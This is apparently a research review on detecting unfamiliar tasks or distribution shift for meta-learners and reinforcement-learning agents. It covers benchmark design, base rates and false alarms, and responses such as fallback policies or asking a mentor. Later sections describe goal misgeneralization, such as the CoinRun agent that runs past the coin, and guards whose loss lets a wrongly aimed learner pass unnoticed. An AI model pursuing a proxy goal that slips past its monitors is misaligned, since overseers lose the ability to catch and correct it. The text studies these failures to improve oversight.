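A hypothetical detector flags 5% of tasks with old classes, 30% of tasks with new classes from the same dataset, and 95% of tasks from other datasets. If the new-class tasks count as familiar and make up half of the familiar tasks, the detector has a false-alarm rate of 17.5% and catches 95% of foreign tasks. If they count as foreign and make up half of the foreign tasks, its false-alarm rate is 5% and it catches 62.5% of foreign tasks.

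The choice also affects which learner looks best. Setlur and colleagues compared prototypical networks, a simplified MAML, and two methods that fit a standard classifier (ridge regression or a support vector machine) to learned features. In one test, the task was to recognise photographs of shoes with a certain pair of attributes. The table gives accuracies in percent with five examples per class.

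| Method | Shoes, familiar attributes | Shoes, new attributes | miniImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 86.6 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Ridge regression | 85.6 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| Support vector machine | 85.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Simplified MAML | 80.1 | 68.1 | 76.0 |

The top three methods rank in the same order in both shoe tests, but in the reverse order on miniImageNet's new classes. The new classes seem to be responsible, rather than the different pictures, because all four methods ranked as they had on shoes when Setlur and colleagues tested them on unused photographs of miniImageNet's training classes. However, the shoe results show that a shift doesn't always reverse the order.

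A benchmark can also rank the worse learner higher by chance. Setlur and colleagues compared two learners on random sets of 20 classes, drawn from 120 classes over which their accuracies differed by half a percentage point. The worse learner scored higher in 15 of 100 draws. Each comparison used 20,000 tasks, so the errors came from having too few classes. In a similar comparison with a pool of 552 classes, the worse learner never scored higher when the test used 160 classes.

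These experiments measured accuracy, not detection, but tests of detectors are also limited by the number of datasets they use. Chen and colleagues took EBML's foreign image tasks from five datasets, and drawing more tasks from them would not add sources. Even if a detector works on all five sources in a random sample, it could still fail on up to 45% of such sources, at 95% confidence.

### When foreign tasks are rare

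EBML's tests contained roughly as many foreign tasks as familiar ones. Foreign tasks may be much rarer in real use, in which case most alarms can be false even if the detector is good.

Suppose 1 task in 100 is foreign, and a detector catches 95% of foreign tasks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 tasks, 100 are foreign, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar tasks, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of foreign and familiar tasks, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

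In general, if a share π of tasks is foreign, and the detector flags a share t of the foreign tasks and a share f of the familiar ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

To apply this to a published FPR95, we need to know which class is positive. Chen and colleagues don't specify this in their main text, so the table shows EBML's results under both readings, again with 1 foreign task in 100.

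| Test | FPR95 | Correct alarms if foreign is positive | Correct alarms if familiar is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 14.2% | 6% | 15% |
| Images, better classifier | 3.6% | 21% | 16% |
| Molecules | 1.4% | 41% | 17% |

If familiar tasks are the positive class, the detector accepts 95% of them by definition, so it raises false alarms on the other 5% in every test. At that threshold, even if a detector caught every unfamiliar task, only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

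Chen and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on which class is positive, and one baseline's results suggest which class that is. On one of the two image classifiers, this baseline had an AUROC of exactly 50.00% and an FPR95 of exactly 95.00%, as expected if every task received the same score. For a constant score, the usual straight-line calculation gives an area of (1 + p)/2, where p is the positive class's share of the tasks. The reported area of 70.83% implies that p is 5/12, and five of the twelve datasets were foreign. So foreign is probably the positive class, in which case the alarm for molecules would be right about two times in five.

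If 1% of tasks are foreign, a detector that catches 95% of them needs a false-alarm rate below 1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Verifying a rate that low takes many familiar tasks. If a detector flags 5 out of 500 familiar tasks, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The share of correct alarms could then be anywhere from 29% to 75%.

### A gap around the familiar tasks

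Researchers often test on foreign tasks that are well separated from the familiar ones. For example, EBML's sine-wave test leaves a gap between the familiar and foreign amplitudes. No test wave has an amplitude of 4.1, although a real stream of tasks would probably include amplitudes close to that.

The wave test was still the hardest of the three in the table above. The image test took its unfamiliar tasks from entirely different datasets, and Zhang, Ni and colleagues' results on blurred and redrawn pictures suggest that good scores on a change of dataset don't carry over to subtle changes.

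Subtle changes arguably matter less because they usually do little harm, but the tests should then measure harm as well as distance from the training tasks, since greater distance doesn't always mean greater harm. With one labelled image per class, the image classifier without EBML's adaptation was 74.7% accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which counted as foreign, but only 51.9% accurate on textures, which counted as familiar. To get a perfect score, a detector must flag the digits and pass the textures. This correctly identifies where the tasks came from, but it would mislead a user in both cases if they took the alarm to mean "don't trust this prediction".

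### Alarms about harmless shifts

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on both benign and harmful shifts, using TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL. The detectors flag queries that have drifted away from the support set, rather than whole tasks.

Their own monitor, CALD, resets the network before each batch of 128 unlabelled queries, then briefly retrains its last layers on two objectives. One rewards correct answers on labelled familiar examples, called anchors. The other rewards answers on the new batch that contradict the network's original predictions. If the batch resembles the familiar data, the objectives conflict and the loss on the anchors stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, they conflict less and the anchor loss falls, so CALD raises an alarm when this loss is unusually low compared with familiar batches.

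Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which was true of seven datasets. Every detector's threshold allowed about 5% false alarms on data that had not shifted at all. Averaging their results over the seven datasets of each kind gives these alarm rates:

| Detector | Harmful shifts | Benign shifts |
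|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Network's highest predicted probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, which uses gradients | 76% | 36% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |

The nearest-neighbour detector's alarm rate on harmful shifts looks quite good by itself, but the detector raised alarms just as often on harmless shifts. CALD on TabICL did better than simply checking the highest predicted probability, but only because it raised fewer alarms on harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can raise these false alarms.

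The averages also hide very uneven results. On TabICL, CALD flagged every benign batch in a bank-marketing dataset and none in an adult-income dataset. The highest-probability check flagged every shifted batch of the income data, even though the network was 9.4 points more accurate after the shift.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why some false alarms are unavoidable. A shift changes accuracy only by changing how much of the data falls in regions where the network makes mistakes. A monitor without labels can't locate those regions, so it also reacts to shifts that don't affect accuracy.

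The advertised false-alarm rate of 5% therefore applies only when the data has not shifted. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 batches have a harmful shift, 190 have a benign one and 800 have none. At its average rates on TabICL, CALD would raise about 10 correct alarms, 81 alarms for benign shifts and 40 for unshifted data. Only 7% of the alarms would indicate a real loss of accuracy. This mix of batches is invented, but benign shifts are probably common wherever customers, seasons or equipment change.

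### Settings chosen with known foreign data

A detector's designer has to choose its other settings as well as its threshold. For their main results, Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate separately for each dataset and network, using data they knew to be shifted. A user waiting for an unknown shift can't do this. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover these results, but they also report that a single fixed learning rate gives similar detection on average.

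The average is reassuring, but it may hide large changes on particular datasets. With the tuned learning rate, CALD on TabPFN detected every shifted batch in a test built from CIFAR-10. In a separate analysis with a fixed learning rate, the average anchor losses for familiar and shifted batches in that test were nearly the same, which leaves little difference for the alarm to detect.

Tuning on one kind of foreign task may also fail to help with another, as Setlur and colleagues found for accuracy. Benchmarks usually provide validation classes, separate from the training and test classes, for choosing which saved version of a learner to use. On the FC-100 benchmark, choosing by validation accuracy gave test accuracy 0.7 to 1.2 points lower, depending on the method, than picking the best version for the test classes. On miniImageNet, a prototypical network's validation accuracy held steady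 or kept rising after the thirtieth round of training while its test accuracy fell. Choosing with fresh examples of the training classes instead worked well on one benchmark and badly on another.

*MetaOOD (2024)* addresses the related problem of choosing a detector for a new dataset without labels, which it describes as largely unexplored. It selects among detectors that work on single examples, based on how they performed on earlier benchmarks and how similar the new dataset is to the old ones. This is a form of meta-learning, so it could choose badly for a dataset unlike any of those benchmarks, where the detector would matter most.

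### Results from other groups

The people who invent a detector usually also test it, choosing the out-of-distribution tasks, the baselines and the amount of tuning. Even honest researchers know their own method's settings better than a rival's. For example, Chen and colleagues did not include LUMA among their regression baselines, although its first version had appeared the year before. Their results and those of Park and colleagues therefore don't show which of the two methods is better.

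Comparisons by other groups can lead to different conclusions about a detector. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, which showed the weakness of energy models on high-dimensional data, also found that training with labels significantly improved detection on natural data from outside the training distribution. The training method can therefore matter as well as the type of model.

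Nguyen and colleagues also tested another group's method, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which is trained on synthetic data whose causes change over time so that it can handle shifts rather than flag them. On the 14 datasets, it did not close the accuracy gap, and it measurably worsened results on three, including CIFAR-10. Many of these shifts were not gradual changes over time, so the test was partly outside the method's intended use, though users will often not know which kind of shift they have.

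All these tests used benchmark data, where the researchers knew in advance which examples had shifted. They don't show how a task-level detector would perform in a working prediction service for tables or on a robot outside the laboratory. Its performance with learned optimizers in large training runs is also unknown, since Vítků and colleagues tested a guard rather than a detector.

### What a better test would measure

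A more informative test would increase the shift gradually. For sine waves, it could raise the amplitude from 4 to 5 in steps of 0.1 and report the alarm rate and the prediction error at each step. A designer could then see whether the alarm starts before the predictions become too poor to use.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a test of this sort on photographs of birds, where the background can mislead the learner. As they gradually increased the share of birds on unusual backgrounds, CALD's AUROC rose from 0.5 with no shift to 1.0 at the most severe shift, in step with the loss of accuracy. In a second test, on artificial data, they moved the inputs in a direction that doesn't affect the correct label. A move of 0.7 standard deviations left the AUROC near 0.5, but CALD flagged moves of 2.1 and 7.1 even though they were harmless, an error that a test with only harmful shifts would have missed.

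The designer should also fix the threshold and all other settings before seeing any foreign data. CALD's theory shows what such a procedure can guarantee. If the threshold is the lowest fraction α of the anchor losses from K familiar batches, the chance of a false alarm on another familiar batch is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

With α = 5% and the 50 batches that Nguyen and colleagues used, the limit is about 7%. It applies only if the new batch comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover benign shifts. Ideally, a different group would then choose the foreign tasks, from many sources rather than five, and keep them secret until the detector is final.

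Finally, the results should help users weigh the consequences of errors, since a single accuracy figure can't show whether an alarm is worth having. The detector in the base-rate example raises 590 alarms, of which 95 are correct, so a person who checks every alarm makes about 6.2 checks for each foreign task caught. That effort is easy to justify if missing the task would lead to a wrong diagnosis, but probably not if it would lead to a slightly worse film recommendation. A benchmark can't measure these consequences for each user, but it can report how many errors of each kind occur at a fixed threshold and how much accuracy is lost on the missed tasks, so that users can do the calculation with their own numbers.

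## What to do after an alarm

What a system should do after an alarm also depends on how serious its errors would be. It can abstain, collect more examples, pull the task towards the learned prior as EBML does, switch to a generic learner, or ask a person or a stronger system. Researchers disagree about which response is best, probably in part because mistakes are much more serious in some of the applications they have in mind than in others.

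### When switching pays

Suppose a meta-learner has an average loss of 0.1 on familiar tasks and 1.0 on foreign ones, while a generic learner has 0.4 and 0.5. If the current task is foreign with probability p, the expected losses are

$$\text{meta-learner: } 0.1(1-p) + 1.0\,p \qquad \text{generic learner: } 0.4(1-p) + 0.5\,p$$

The generic learner has the lower expected loss only if p is above 37.5%. In general, let a be the extra loss from using the generic learner on a familiar task (here 0.3) and b the loss it saves on a foreign one (here 0.5). Switching then pays when

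$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the meta-learner's loss on foreign tasks is 10 instead of 1.0, b rises to 9.5 and the threshold falls to about 3%.

Take the detector whose alarms are correct 16% of the time when 1 task in 100 is foreign. After an alarm, keeping the meta-learner has an expected loss of 0.24 if foreign tasks cost it 1.0, while switching has 0.42, so the system should ignore the alarm. If foreign tasks cost the meta-learner 10, keeping it has an expected loss of 1.68 and the system should switch. Averaged over all tasks, including those without an alarm, the losses are:

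| Rule | Foreign tasks cost the meta-learner 1.0 | Foreign tasks cost the meta-learner 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the meta-learner | 0.109 | 0.199 |
| Switch after every alarm | 0.119 | 0.124 |
| Always use the generic learner | 0.401 | 0.401 |

The same detector therefore does slight harm in one application and removes more than a third of the loss in another.

These losses should be averages over the tasks that trigger the alarm. If the detector mostly flags foreign tasks that the meta-learner handles well, as with the MNIST digits in EBML's test, b is smaller and the threshold is higher. If the meta-learner still outperforms the fallback on those tasks, b is negative and the system should never switch.

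A designer rarely knows p or the losses exactly, but can estimate a threshold from data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an agent that runs an electricity network and hands over to a conventional optimisation program when its uncertainty is too high. The method compares the agent with a reference policy on held-out data and marks states as critical where the agent does much worse. It then sets the threshold so that the agent's uncertainty falls below it in only a chosen share of critical states. With 200 critical states and a share of 5%, the fallback would miss ten. This directly limits the missed harm, but not the number of harmless states that trigger the fallback.

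The threshold can also stop working when the data shift. *SAFECAST* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, reports that thresholds calibrated only on familiar runs can give late warnings, or none, when the images or instructions change. Training and calibrating on deliberately altered images and instructions made detection more reliable.

### More than two options

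The same calculation works for other responses. Suppose the loss on a foreign task is 10 for the meta-learner and 3 for the generic learner, and the loss from asking an expert is 0.6 on any task, including her time and her mistakes. The meta-learner has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that the task is foreign, is below about 4%. The generic learner has the lowest between 4% and 8%, and the expert above 8%.

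Collecting more examples is worthwhile if they might change the decision. In the earlier example, the alarm is correct 16% of the time and the generic learner loses 0.5 on foreign tasks. If more examples could settle whether the task is foreign, the system would always pick the better learner, for an expected loss of 0.16. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.24 if the meta-learner loses 1.0 on foreign tasks, and 0.42 if it loses 10. More examples can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 0.08 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, apart from any accuracy the learners gain from them.

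| Response | What it needs | Cost of a false alarm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A task that can wait or go elsewhere | A lost answer | Doing nothing may be dangerous |
| Collect more examples | Labels, and a task that stays the same | Delay and labelling | The examples may not reveal the shift |
| Move towards the learned prior | Old knowledge that partly applies | Usually little | Negative transfer |
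| Switch to a generic learner | Enough data or time to learn | Lower accuracy | Slow or harmful learning |
| Ask a person or stronger system | An expert who knows the task | The expert's time | The request comes too late, or the expert is wrong |

In EBML's tests, moving towards the prior did no harm on familiar tasks but helped very little on unfamiliar ones. Responses that replace the learner's decision can help more. Several experiments have tested them, mostly with ordinary trained agents rather than meta-learners, so the results are evidence about handing over control, not about few-shot learning.

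### Defaulting to a safe policy

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested a simple rule called Buffer-Based as a fallback for Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning system for video streaming. Pensieve learns from records of network speeds to choose the resolution of each few seconds of video before the connection speed is known. The score rewarded high resolution and subtracted points for pauses and for jumps between resolutions.

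Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network data, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four synthetic. Pensieve beat Buffer-Based on all six when it was trained and tested on the same kind of data. On the 30 combinations where the training and test data differed, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than picking resolutions at random.

They compared three signals for switching:

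- A novelty detector learned the range of recent network speeds in the training data, and the system switched after three unfamiliar readings in a row.
- An agent ensemble measured how much five separately trained agents disagreed about the next action.
- A value ensemble measured how much five networks disagreed about the future score of a single agent.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the thresholds so that all three versions scored the same on familiar data. That score was above Buffer-Based's but below Pensieve's, so the protection lowered performance even when the data hadn't shifted.

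On shifted data, all three versions had better worst-case, mean and median scores than Pensieve alone. The novelty detector had the best worst-case and mean scores, while the value ensemble had the highest maximum. The agent ensemble did much worse, with a mean below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that agents with different starting weights learn different but equally good policies, so they disagree even on familiar data and the threshold has to be too lenient to catch real shifts.

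The novelty detector also trained in under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each agent and four for each value network. It probably succeeded partly because the shift was in network speeds, which it measured directly.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can switch to Buffer-Based at any time, but asking a human expert takes up the expert's time, so the timing of requests matters more. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this timing in agents with goal misgeneralization. These agents stay capable in a new environment but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training, like the agent that goes to red things instead of doors.

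Trinh and colleagues tested the methods in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing. The agent learned to run to the right, and during testing it would jump over the coin and keep going. Another agent, trained with the coin in random places, served as the mentor. Each request for help gave the mentor control for one time step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the rewards when the methods asked for help equally often.

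Five signals based on the agent's action probabilities, such as a low probability for its preferred action, all raised the reward even when requests were rare. None was significantly better than the others. Deep SVDD, a detector that measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, did better than these signals when it used the agent's internal features, but barely better when it used raw images.

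Asking for help at random moments significantly beat all five action-based signals and roughly matched the best detector. Agents using the action-based signals mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after they had already passed the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, so some came early enough.

Trinh and colleagues then trained asking policies on the test levels themselves, which a designer couldn't normally do, to find out how much better a signal could be. Both policies did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone. One policy received the raw image, and asked on 11.4% of the steps with a coin in view and never otherwise. The other received only the agent's internal features, and asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

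Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could always succeed by running right, so nothing rewarded it for noticing the coin. A signal built on those features therefore can't respond to a coin in the wrong place, whatever threshold the designer sets.

### Nineteen environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, made up of three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm problems. In each, a novice trained on one version of the tasks and then faced a harder or unfamiliar version with a simulated expert available. The reward at each step under expert control was

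$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and α, between 0 and 1, sets the price of help. If an expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar{R}$ is 0.2. At α = 0.5, handing over the whole run leaves 5 of the 10 points, while handing over ten steps costs 1 point. Danesh and colleagues combined the results for several prices into one score.

The expert isn't available during training, so the designer has to find another way to tune the rule for when the novice asks for help. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weakened novice, used the normal novice as its expert on the training tasks, and kept the threshold that worked best for that pair. Methods tuned this way performed better in 14 of the 19 environments. The procedure requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do after the shift, and the researchers left out environments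 where they couldn't produce a suitable weakened novice.

No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Signals based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun test. A designer therefore can't expect a signal that did well in one published test to work elsewhere.

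The practical methods also left a lot of room for improvement. Policies for deciding when to ask for help did substantially better in ten of the 19 environments when they were trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. When a robot arm had to pack boxes, even the weakest of these policies scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best practical method, and the gaps were larger on the other four robot problems. In 15 environments, these policies did better when they were given the raw observations as well as the novice's features, which fits the explanation of the missing coin.

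The simulated experts' reliability never changed, but a person's changes with fatigue and bias. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) therefore bases the decision to defer on the expert's recent record. This worked better than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. In the example with three options, if fatigue raises the loss for asking from 0.6 to 1.0, the system should ask only when p is above 23% instead of 8%.

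### Knowing that something is wrong but not what to do

A system can detect a change reliably and still respond to it badly. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) trained a controller for a simulated two-legged walker from camera images, then made the walker's torso three or five times heavier. A simple detector recognised the change with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even for torso weights that weren't used to calibrate it.

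Most responses to the alarm failed, including penalising plans with uncertain outcomes. Fine-tuning the controller lowered its score on the normal walker by 20 points in one set of runs and 50 in another. A learned correction applied in every state lowered that score by 410 points.

The most reliable response was to train a separate small network for each known kind of shift, using data collected after the shift, and to add its correction only when the system identified that shift. This raised the heavier walkers' scores by 5 to 8 points without a significant loss on the normal walker. But the heavier walkers scored only about 26 before the correction, while the controller scored over 900 after a change in friction that did little harm, so even the corrected walkers were failing almost completely. When Zhao changed the gearing of the motors instead, the correction lowered the score by 17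 points, though this could be chance.

The detector also couldn't identify the type of shift. Eight methods for telling known shifts from new ones had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67. A person who gets such an alarm still has to find out what changed.

Other robot studies from 2026 report similar problems. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who could predict a robot policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably helped. It also cites RESCUE, which found that alarms can come too late or cause unnecessary interventions. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), an alarm makes a robot do nothing, repeat its last action or end the run. The paper describes these responses as tests of whether a score can trigger an action, not as ways to recover.

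A fallback designed for a specific emergency can work much better. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a walking robot that switches to a balancing policy when a monitor predicts an unrecoverable fall or is very uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. It reduced failures at every strength of push, especially when the walking policy had to use noisy sensors. Under the strongest pushes, confident predictions of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time for the robot to fall more safely, but it is too short for any fallback that first has to learn the task.

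### When the fallback does harm

The switching rule treats the generic learner's loss as fixed, but in reinforcement learning it usually starts high and falls slowly. Suppose a meta-learner loses 1.0 on every attempt at a foreign task. A generic learner loses 3 at first, improves steadily over 100 attempts and loses 0.5 from then on. By the hundredth attempt it has lost 75 more than the meta-learner, and it needs another 150 attempts to recover that difference. If the task lasts for fewer than 250 attempts, switching increases the total loss.

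The system can't wait for the generic learner to improve if one of the learner's early mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. It may get trapped if it tries both and may miss the high reward if it tries neither. Extra computation doesn't help, because the missing information is in the environment.

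Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what she would do in the current state. The agent asks in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it has learned from similar ones. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's over time, while the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proved only that the agent would avoid catastrophe with high probability.

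The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that knowledge carries over between similar states. CoinRun shows how this can fail, since two states that differ only in the position of the coin looked alike to the agent. The guarantee is also slow when states have many dimensions. The bound on the total reward lost relative to the mentor grows with the number of steps T as

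$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants, the average loss per step after a million steps is 0.03 with one dimension and 0.53 with ten.

Abstaining isn't always safe. A robot that stops mid-stride may fall, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. The designer has to check the default action in the situations where alarms are likely, just as with any other policy.

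### A loss that leaves something out

A guard that compares losses can do harm without visible failure, because a learner pursuing the wrong goal may pass the check if the measured loss omits something the designers want. This is an inference from how guards work, and the experiments on guards for learned optimizers didn't test it.

Suppose a guard for CoinRun measured only how quickly the agent reached the end of the level. The agent that ignores the coin would score very well, so the guard would keep it. Switching to a generic learner trained on the same measure wouldn't help, because that learner wouldn't be rewarded for collecting the coin either.

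*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result of this kind, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions how serious such cases are, because many examples depend on very simple systems, and current language models can easily explain why an agent shouldn't collect keys while ignoring the chests they open. This is a fair objection to predictions of catastrophe based on toy games. But a guard can still let the wrong behaviour through whenever its loss omits something important, even if the learner's goal is only slightly wrong.

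One remedy is to add a check that doesn't depend on the same loss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a monitor for inconsistent movements with one for task progress, and reports earlier and more reliable intervention than with either alone. A progress monitor could catch an agent that moves confidently towards the wrong place, provided the designer has specified the right task.

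A person can also review runs at random, whether or not an alarm has gone off. If she reviews 2% of runs and would recognise the wrong goal in any of them, she has an 87% chance of finding it within 100 runs. Where a single bad run can do permanent damage, she has to review the decision before the system acts on it.
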